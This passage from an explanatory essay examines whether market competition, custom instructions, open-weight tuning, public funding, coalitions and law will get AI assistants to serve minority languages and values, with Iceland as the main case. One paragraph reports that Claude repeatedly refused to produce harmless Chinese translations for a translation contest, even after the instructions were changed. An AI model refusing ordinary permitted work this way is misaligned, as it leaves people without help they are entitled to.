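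Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, treating groups of Americans as the users. Mixtures of models matched the groups better as the number of models grew, which supports the weaker condition. Very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest political group to match. In a 2021 survey, the hardest income group to match was people with family incomes of $100,000 or more, the opposite of what we would expect if revenue determined which users models matched best.

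The stronger condition was harder to meet. A single model typically left at least one group with almost no coverage. Two or three models were usually enough to fix this, but religious groups needed four or five, and Mormons and Jews relied heavily on particular models. Such groups have the most to lose if a company leaves the market or retires a model. However, the models in the test weren't competing for users, and the researchers measured average errors, whereas the proofs depend on the worst case.

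### Competition among people who use AI

Competition among people who use AI to make things can also create variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If all the players consult the same chatbot, they all write "salmon" and nobody scores, so some of them will do better by giving an unusual answer or using a different chatbot.

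In a simple version, two producers each choose between making something worth 3 and something worth 2, and share the value if they make the same thing. A lone producer would always choose the more valuable one. When there are two, each settles on choosing it four times out of five, but society would be better off if they chose it only three times out of five.

| How often each producer picks the more popular product | Chance that somebody makes the less popular one |
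|---|---|
| Always (no competition) | 0% |
| Four times in five (equilibrium) | 36% |
| Three times in five (best for society) | 64% |

Raghavan proves in general that more competitors bring more variety, but less than would be best overall. This resembles the radio markets described earlier, where the large group got a fourth station before the small group got a second.

Competition also leaves room for specialist tools. An AI tool that doesn't rank every possible output perfectly can lose customers to some other tool once enough producers are competing. When Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time on its own and Phi-3.5 68%. But with enough players, Phi-3.5 earned more because it had a wider range of good answers. A company that tests models one at a time would miss this advantage.

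These producers profit from being different, but a Hausa-speaking nurse wants the right dose and gains nothing if assistants give different ones. The result is therefore better evidence that AI companies will cater to novelists and advertisers than that they will cater to nurses.

### Costs and customers worth winning

The four papers differ less in their mathematics than in what they take for granted.

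| Analysis | What a company gives up to serve another group | Why it would want to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The users it has now, since it can offer only one model | The group's share of users | A small group needs many rival platforms |
| Collina and colleagues, one user | Nothing | It cares what the user does | Good service if rivals' biases cancel out |
| Collina and colleagues, many users | Nothing, if it can personalise | It cares at least slightly what each user does | Good service with personalisation, but possibly not without |
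| Raghavan | A chance at the more popular product | Fewer rivals in the niche | More variety, but not enough |

The hopeful results rely heavily on the assumption that serving a user well costs the company nothing. In that case, a company that cares even slightly about the user will do it. Once there is a cost, slight interest is no longer enough. A company that values good service to a free user at 10 cents won't spend 40 cents to provide it, and neither will rivals that value it the same.

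Unusually, the companies in these two papers also want users to take particular actions, such as prescribing a drug, even when those users have chosen a rival's model. This fits a company that sells advertising or has a political agenda. A company that relies on subscriptions mainly wants users to subscribe, and may not care what a user in Kano does next.

Competition can make a difference when tuning has a fixed cost. In the earlier example, tuning an assistant for the second invented language would have cost $5 million and added $2.5 million in margin, so the company declined. Suppose the language's speakers already bring the company $4 million without tuning. A rival with none of these users would gain the whole $6.5 million if it tuned its assistant and won them all, leaving it $1.5 million ahead. The first company could then tune its own assistant to win half of them back, but that would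 bring in only $3.25 million, less than the cost.

The leader compares the fixed cost with the extra margin from better service, while a rival compares it with everything the group would bring in. Competition therefore helps groups whose present business is worth taking. If the speakers brought in $1 million instead of $4 million, a rival would gain only $3.5 million by winning them, so none would pay the $5 million fixed cost, however many rivals there were.

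Users also have to notice which assistant is better. All four analyses assume that users respond to quality, and most assume that they pick the best option without error. This is plausible when the flaw is stilted Hausa, but not when it is a safeguard that fails once in a thousand conversations. A company that fixed such a safeguard without announcing it might gain no customers.

The limited evidence on the real market suggests more convergence than specialisation. In Burkert and colleagues' ranking of languages, every major laboratory does dedicated work on Korean, but not every one does so on Indonesian or Tamil. If laboratories were competing for neglected customers, one would expect some to skip Korean and specialise in Indonesian. Some may still specialise in Indonesian, since the ranking doesn't show how many laboratories work on each language in the lower tiers. Models also seem to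 express similar values. The Community Alignment researchers found that nearly all of 21 models gave secular answers in English, even though many religious Americans have money to spend.

### What memory and custom instructions can fix

Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, and some let users write custom instructions, which the assistant reads before every reply. Both are cheap ways to personalise replies without tuning a separate model for each group. A user can ask once for blunt answers, or for advice that takes parents and faith seriously.

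This should work when a model already has the ability but doesn't use it by default. The Community Alignment experiment suggests that models often have the ability, because asking for varied values made traditional answers much more common. The nurse in northern Nigeria may therefore be able to correct much of the mismatch in values by adding two sentences to her prompt.

Instructions can't give a model a skill it lacks. Moure and colleagues found that written notes about a speaker's dysarthria did little to help the models they tested. Raghavan found that rewording a request changed a model's preferred answers much less than switching models did, although the study used small models from 2024 and a word game. Instructions also won't teach an assistant which malaria drugs a clinic in Kano keeps in stock, or reduce the number of tokens that Khmer text takes up.

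Telling an assistant who you are can lead to the worse answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, or to stereotyped ones. Describing the answer you want is probably safer than naming the group you belong to, but that takes practice, and you have to know what is going wrong.

Personal settings also do not apply everywhere a person uses a model. If a bank builds its helpdesk on Claude, the instructions a customer has saved in the Claude app have no effect there.

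Memory could also weaken the competition that makes personalisation safe. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single company with private access to each user can exploit them one by one. In their own model, rivals prevent this because users see what every company would offer them and can freely choose the best. But when a user's current assistant has two years of notes on them, a new one starts with none and has to win them over with a generic service. The current company can therefore serve them slightly worse without losing them. Letting users take their notes with them would reduce this advantage.

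### Tuning an open-weight model

A group that no company wants to serve can download an open-weight model and tune it. Collina and colleagues count these models as impersonal, since everyone who downloads one gets the same thing, but their analysis doesn't consider users changing the model themselves. A diocese could train one on answers that its own members prefer, without persuading a company that there is a market for it. The group also chooses the raters, so a majority outside the group can't outvote it.

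A moderately organised group could afford this. By the earlier estimates, 50,000 comparisons cost $75,000, and answering questions costs 40 cents per user each month. For 10,000 users, that makes $123,000 in the first year, or about $12 each. An engineer's salary could easily double that, but $24 a year is still less than half the price of a $5 monthly plan. The group can reuse its comparisons when a better model comes out, though it has to repeat the training and the tests.

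A tuned model that runs on the group's own computers also appeals to disabled users who don't want to send sensitive documents to a technology company. Tuning a public model has the best record in speech, although Nguyen and colleagues relied on recordings from a project that five large technology companies supported.

A group that tunes an existing model inherits that model's weaknesses. Open-weight models tend to lose more quality outside English than the best commercial ones, and a few thousand comparisons are unlikely to close that gap. A Cambodian group that picked a model whose vocabulary covers Khmer poorly would keep paying for extra tokens. Hidden prejudices may also remain after tuning, as those about African American Language did in Barnhart and colleagues' tests.

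Open weights suit a group that speaks a well-supported language but has different values, such as devout English speakers. They offer less to speakers of Hausa or Makhuwa, who first need a model that is good at their language. A group that uses open weights must also take over the safety testing, and a volunteer committee may be no better than a company at noticing what its tests leave out.

Most of all, a group needs somebody to organise the work and pay for it before it produces any results. A congregation in Texas could raise $123,000 from its members, but ten thousand nurses in northern Nigeria probably could not, although each nurse's share would be about $12.

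## Public money, philanthropy and legal duties

A government or a foundation could give the nurses the $123,000. Either could also pay for recordings and tests that any company may use, or build a model itself. Only a government could require companies to serve people they would otherwise skip. The table applies each approach to the second invented language from earlier, which would cost $5 million to tune for and add $2.5 million in margin.

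| Approach | Who pays | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise the fixed cost | Taxpayers or donors | A little over $2.5 million, to close the company's gap |
| Share data and tests | Whoever produces them | If they replace $3 million of the cost, the company spends $2 million and comes out ahead |
| Build a public model | Taxpayers or donors | At least the full $5 million, plus the cost of answering questions |
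| Impose a legal duty | The company and its other customers | A market the company wants enough to stay in |

Most of the cost of a public model comes from answering users' questions. At 40 cents per user per month, serving 10 million users would cost $48 million a year, nearly ten times the fixed cost. A company with a free plan already covers that expense, so paying the company to improve its assistant is much cheaper than replacing the assistant with a public model.

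A legal duty costs the government almost nothing, but whether it works depends on how much the company earns from its other customers in the country. If they bring in $20 million a year, the company will spend the $5 million needed to comply and stay. If they bring in $1 million, it may leave, and then everyone in the country loses the assistant. Public spending is easiest to justify where speakers are excluded even though they value the work at more than it costs.

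### How Icelandic got into GPT-4

About 350,000 people speak Icelandic. To recover a $5 million fixed cost, a company would need about $14 of extra margin from every speaker, including children. In *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs accepts that sales in such small language markets can't fund language technology, and describes how the state paid for it instead.

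Iceland's parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the digital future of Icelandic in 2014, and a five-year government programme followed in 2019. The government paid the full cost of core projects such as text collections, and refunded companies half of their eligible costs for products that used Icelandic language technology. Members of the public donated thousands of hours of speech through a website. The government released the results under licences that let anyone, including commercial firms, use them free of charge.

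In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to show them this material. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology firm. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, assembled 40 volunteers. GPT-4 gave four answers to each request, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. The volunteers thus supplied both preference data and demonstrations for RLHF in Icelandic.

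OpenAI reports that feedback training produces results with just 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. That comparison overstates the benefit of feedback training, because GPT-4 was a much better model to begin with. When asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 had invented one that means "Donaldi the Fool", while GPT-4 correctly answered Andrés Önd. GPT-4 still made mistakes after one round of feedback training. In an otherwise sensible answer about whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in prams, it put the adjectives for "wind" in the wrong gender. OpenAI gives no test scores from before and after the training, so the volunteers' contribution is hard to measure.

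### What Iceland got for its money

The text may have mattered more than the volunteers. By September 2024, OpenAI had received over four billion words of good Icelandic text, along with tests to measure progress. The ministry reports that OpenAI had by then used the text in every model from GPT-4 Turbo onward, and that scores on Miðeind's tests rose with each update.

The ministry also says that exchanges with Miðeind helped OpenAI improve its support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, whose larger and more multilingual vocabulary made languages such as Bengali cheaper to process. Iceland, a small, rich country, may therefore have helped make AI slightly cheaper in Bangladesh, although OpenAI had its own reasons to want a better vocabulary. The ministry wrote its account with Miðeind, which has an interest in the project looking successful.

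A later and more sober paper by Miðeind staff, *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025), describes Erlendur, a translation service they built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose that model because they found it better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. Erlendur looks up words in an Icelandic dictionary before it translates and runs the result through a separate grammar checker, because language models still produced ungrammatical sentences and made-up words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't produce an Icelandic closing quotation mark, so the researchers had it write French quotation marks and replaced them afterwards.

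In a 2025 contest for translating English into Icelandic, a human translator came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Miðeind's system, Erlendur, came third, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Claude 4 finished between eighth and tenth. Google's model beat OpenAI's even though Google had not taken part in the volunteer project. It may have been trained on Iceland's open data, or it may just have been a stronger model. Miðeind has since switched Erlendur to Gemini.

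Iceland had gained access and influence, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model that was worse in Icelandic than the last one. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues faced the same lack of control when Claude repeatedly refused to produce harmless Chinese translations for another part of the contest. Changing the instructions didn't help, so they used an OpenAI model for that part.

The work also needs continued funding. The ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposed at least 100 million krónur a year for core projects, 60 million for grants to put the technology to use and 40 million for maintenance. That comes to roughly $1.5 million a year, or about $4 per speaker, whereas the same budget for a language with ten million speakers would be 15 cents each. Icelandic costs a lot to support per speaker, and it has support because Iceland is rich and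 its parliament cares about the language.

Icelanders are now debating whether to keep supplying foreign companies or build more at home. Arnþórsson (2026) called public data a national resource in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* and argued that the state must create its own language model. Einarsson (2026) argued in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* that Iceland need not buy its "AI sovereignty" from abroad. The culture minister had defined that term as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence AI technology. In October 2026, a government-appointed expert group presented 69 proposals in ten policy areas, including language technology (All Things Nordic, *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre*, 2026).

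### Public models and public tests

A state that builds its own model doesn't have to worry about a foreign company's next release, but it pays much more. In 2023, Singapore's government announced a S$70 million programme, part of which went to SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of open-weight models for South-East Asian languages. The programme's budget is over 30 times what Iceland planned to spend in a year, though SEA-LION covers a region with hundreds of millions of people. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first versions from scratch. For later ones, it adapted open-weight models from companies such as Google and Meta, so the public paid for the regional work and private companies had already paid for most of the rest.

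India's government has concentrated on translation. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI is trained on just a few* describes Bhashini, a government translation system trained on local languages in a country with 22 official ones. A translation system can work with any assistant, turning an Odia speaker's question into English and the answer back into Odia, so the government doesn't have to keep up with the newest models. But the assistant receives only the English, so if the translation loses a polite form or an idiom for wanting to die, the assistant can't recover it. It will also still give advice from the English-speaking world's point of view.

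Other governments have backed models. The World Economic Forum lists two Arabic models from the United Arab Emirates and a Nigerian plan, announced in 2024, to train a model on five low-resource languages and accented English. The Nordic countries share a model, GPT-SW3, which *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes as covering most of the region's languages. These programmes are hard to rank, because language or download counts don't show whether people chose the public model over ChatGPT.

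Results in Irish help show how much a public model is likely to add. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test of Irish grammar, included UCCIX, a model that researchers had tuned specifically for Irish. The test's creators knew of no leading multilingual model that explicitly supported the language. Even so, two of Google's Gemini 3 models came top of the leaderboard described in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*, published by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the Irish state agency for Irish-speaking areas. If a company's general-purpose model is already the best in a language that it doesn't officially support, a government would have to spend heavily to beat it.

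The leaderboard itself is a much cheaper kind of public help. On it, Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro in Irish, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had slipped down the rankings as newer models arrived. A school that wants an Irish-speaking assistant can use these results to choose one, and a company with a poor score can see that its model's Irish needs work. Every developer can use a shared test, whereas a subsidy to one company may help only that company's users.

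Such tests need native speakers. For *Irish-BLiMP*, three native speakers each judged about a thousand sentence pairs and were right 90% of the time, well ahead of the models. Machine translation is cheaper, but Icelandic test sets that were machine-translated and never checked have often contained badly flawed questions. A poor test can be worse than none if a company spends money improving its score on it.

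### The Gates-convened commitment

On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced the largest attempt so far to share these costs. *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the initial signatories, 60 by the foundation's count. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and NVIDIA, as well as Bhashini, AI Singapore, the World Bank and African research groups such as Masakhane. The OpenAI Foundation signed, but the OpenAI company, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

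The goal is that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories plan to work in four areas:

- building open language data that any developer can use
- measuring progress with tests
- turning the data into models and applications
- protecting privacy, consent and communities' control of their data as the tools spread

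Open data is what economists call a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for the others. Each company therefore does best if someone else pays for it. A coalition can solve this problem if its members monitor one another's contributions. Similarly, the five technology companies behind the Speech Accessibility Project shared the cost of recording disabled speakers.

But the commitment is loose. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which contains the full text, includes no sum of money, no target for any particular language and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. It does promise progress reports. The foundation left the coalition's structure, governance and detailed plans to be worked out over the following year. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026),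 a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps.

The week before, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers. Some of that may pay for language work, but it isn't the coalition's budget. Whether $1 billion would be enough depends on what counts as serving a language. For a thousand languages, collecting 50,000 comparisons in each would cost $75 million at the earlier estimate of $75,000 per language, while full tuning would cost $5 billion at the hypothetical $5 million per language.

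The coalition aims partly to coordinate existing work, so a signatory could meet its promise by continuing as before. Google, for example, was already funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech covering every district of India. The commitment will have made a difference only if companies do something in 2027 that they had not planned in 2025.

Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, acknowledged to the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Anthropic therefore knows about at least some of the gaps, so ignorance doesn't explain them. Kelly added that Anthropic could not achieve the benefits it wants in health and education without getting languages right. That gives the company a reason to act that doesn't depend on revenue from African users, but only its spending will show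 how strong that reason is.

Governments in rich countries are unlikely to make up the difference. Pollard (2026) reports in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations cut their development aid in 2025. According to the commitment's text, better language tools also won't reach people without electricity, an internet connection and a cheap device.

### What the law requires

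Accessibility law comes closest to requiring companies to serve unprofitable users. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to a list of products and services that includes computers, smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shopping, but doesn't name AI assistants. A bank that puts a chatbot in its customer app should still have to make it accessible, because the app is part of a banking service. It is less clear how much of a general assistant such as Claude the Act covers, beyond the pages where consumers buy a subscription.

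The Act deals mainly with how people operate a product. It can require a company to label buttons for screen readers. A product that takes spoken commands must also offer a way to use it without speech, but a company can meet that requirement by adding a text box, without making its speech recogniser any better at understanding people with dysarthria. Very small service firms are exempt, and other companies can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. The duty is therefore weakest where the fixed cost of serving a group is high and the group is small.

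In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bans discrimination by businesses open to the public, but courts have disagreed about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Federal agencies have a clearer duty to buy accessible technology when they can. As with university purchases, this makes some of a seller's revenue depend on whether disabled people can use its products.

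The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules about whom developers test on to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or marking exams. Their developers will have to use data that adequately represents the people the system is for, look for biases and follow EU accessibility rules. An ordinary chat assistant isn't high-risk by default. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't set a minimum list of languages.

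Some laws require tests on particular groups. New York City requires employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to get a yearly bias audit. The audit must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to compare them by disability or language. It works because a hiring tool produces simple outcomes that an auditor can count. No one has an equally simple measure of whether an AI assistant gives good advice to a devout user.

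No major AI law appears to require a company to offer an assistant in a minority language or to test its safety there. Older language laws don't require this either. Iceland's 2011 language act, which the ministry quotes in its plan, requires state and local governments to preserve Icelandic and see that it is used, but doesn't require this of OpenAI. Quebec requires software on sale there to be available in French, unless no French version exists. This rule helps French speakers when a company has already paid the fixed cost of a French version, but it doesn't require any company to produce one.

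A modest duty to publish safety results for every language a company advertises might do more good than a duty to serve. Companies could comply by testing those languages or by advertising fewer of them. Either way, a Hausa speaker would know more than they do now. But companies might stop advertising small languages and go on serving them with even less care.

### Paying for what rich companies could afford

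Iceland gave four billion words of text to a company that could have paid for them. Volunteers trained GPT-4 in Icelandic, while Outlier advertises up to $30 an hour for comparable work in Finnish. It is fair to ask why taxpayers and volunteers should cover these costs for some of the world's most valuable companies.

Whether a subsidy is justified depends on what the company would have done without it. OpenAI has strong reasons to improve its Hindi, so a subsidy for Hindi would mostly pay for work it would do anyway. It has little reason to spend $5 million on Icelandic and even less to spend it on Makhuwa. Refusing to help on principle would save public money, but speakers of these languages would bear most of the loss. Languages in between, such as Tamil, are harder to judge, because a company that expects a subsidy has a reason to delay work it would soon have paid for itself.

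Open licences reduce the problem, because the public isn't buying an advantage for one firm. Miðeind could build its translation service on whichever company's model was best that year. A funder can also promise to pay only once independent speakers find that an assistant meets a set standard. Governments and the Gates Foundation used a similar promise to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. With an assistant, the funder would have to hold back part of the money for later models, since Claude's Icelandic got worse between versions.

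### Coverage without quality

The Gates-convened goal counts people who will be "able to use" AI tools, so a company could claim to have reached them with a tool that works badly. In an example from the foundation's annual report, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model might translate this as her having "thrown away water". A count of supported languages would include her language even if the model made such mistakes.

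The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which signed the commitment, has called on the other signatories to test their systems on low-resource languages. Iceland's ministry wants developers to go further and report one overall score that falls when a model's quality varies between languages. Suppose one model scores 95, 95 and 50 in three languages and another scores 80 in all three. Both average 80. Subtracting the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from each average lowers the first model's score to about 59 and leaves the second at 80. A company that wanted a high score would then have to work on its worst language first.

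However, a company could also raise its score by dropping the third language, so someone else has to set the list of languages. The ministry also wants companies to check that safeguards, such as those against bomb-making instructions, work in smaller languages as well as in English. Grammar tests would not show whether they do.

### Communities that want control of their data

Some communities don't want to hand over their language on a company's terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has spent years recording speakers of te reo Māori. It refused to sell its recordings to an outside company, and it licenses its data under the principle of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, so that uses of the data should benefit Māori. Governments discouraged the language in the past, so many Māori see little justice in having outsiders collect it and sell it back to them.

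Te Hiku still uses AI. According to the World Economic Forum, the chipmaker NVIDIA helped it build speech recognition that Te Hiku says transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy. Te Hiku uses this system in its transcription tool. A community that keeps its recordings can still have AI in its own language, but it has to find the money and engineers itself. ChatGPT may also stay worse at the language than it could have been, which would affect young speakers who use it anyway.

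The Gates-convened commitment promises both open licences and respect for data sovereignty, the principle that a community should decide who uses its data and how. These promises can conflict. Under the licences that Iceland chose, anyone can build a commercial product from the data, and no Icelander can later object to a particular use. Iceland wanted this because its main fear was that companies would ignore its language, but a people whose main fear is exploitation will want to control how its data is used. The Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, runs a platform on which communities can share data on their own terms, so some of it could stay restricted.

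Even in Iceland, some authors were unwilling to donate their books because they worried that free digital copies would reduce their sales and that models would imitate their style. The programme negotiated a compromise with the Writers' Union, under which it cuts donated books into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and leaves out the authors' names by default. A model can learn literary Icelandic from the fragments, but it can't reproduce a whole novel or learn to write like a named author.

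Agreements like this require someone with the authority to negotiate. Iceland has a government and a writers' union, and Te Hiku has the trust of many of the people it records. Many languages have no such body, or have several that disagree. A Makhuwa speaker who would gladly exchange an hour of recordings for a better assistant can't accept on behalf of other speakers, and a local leader who refuses may not represent them either.
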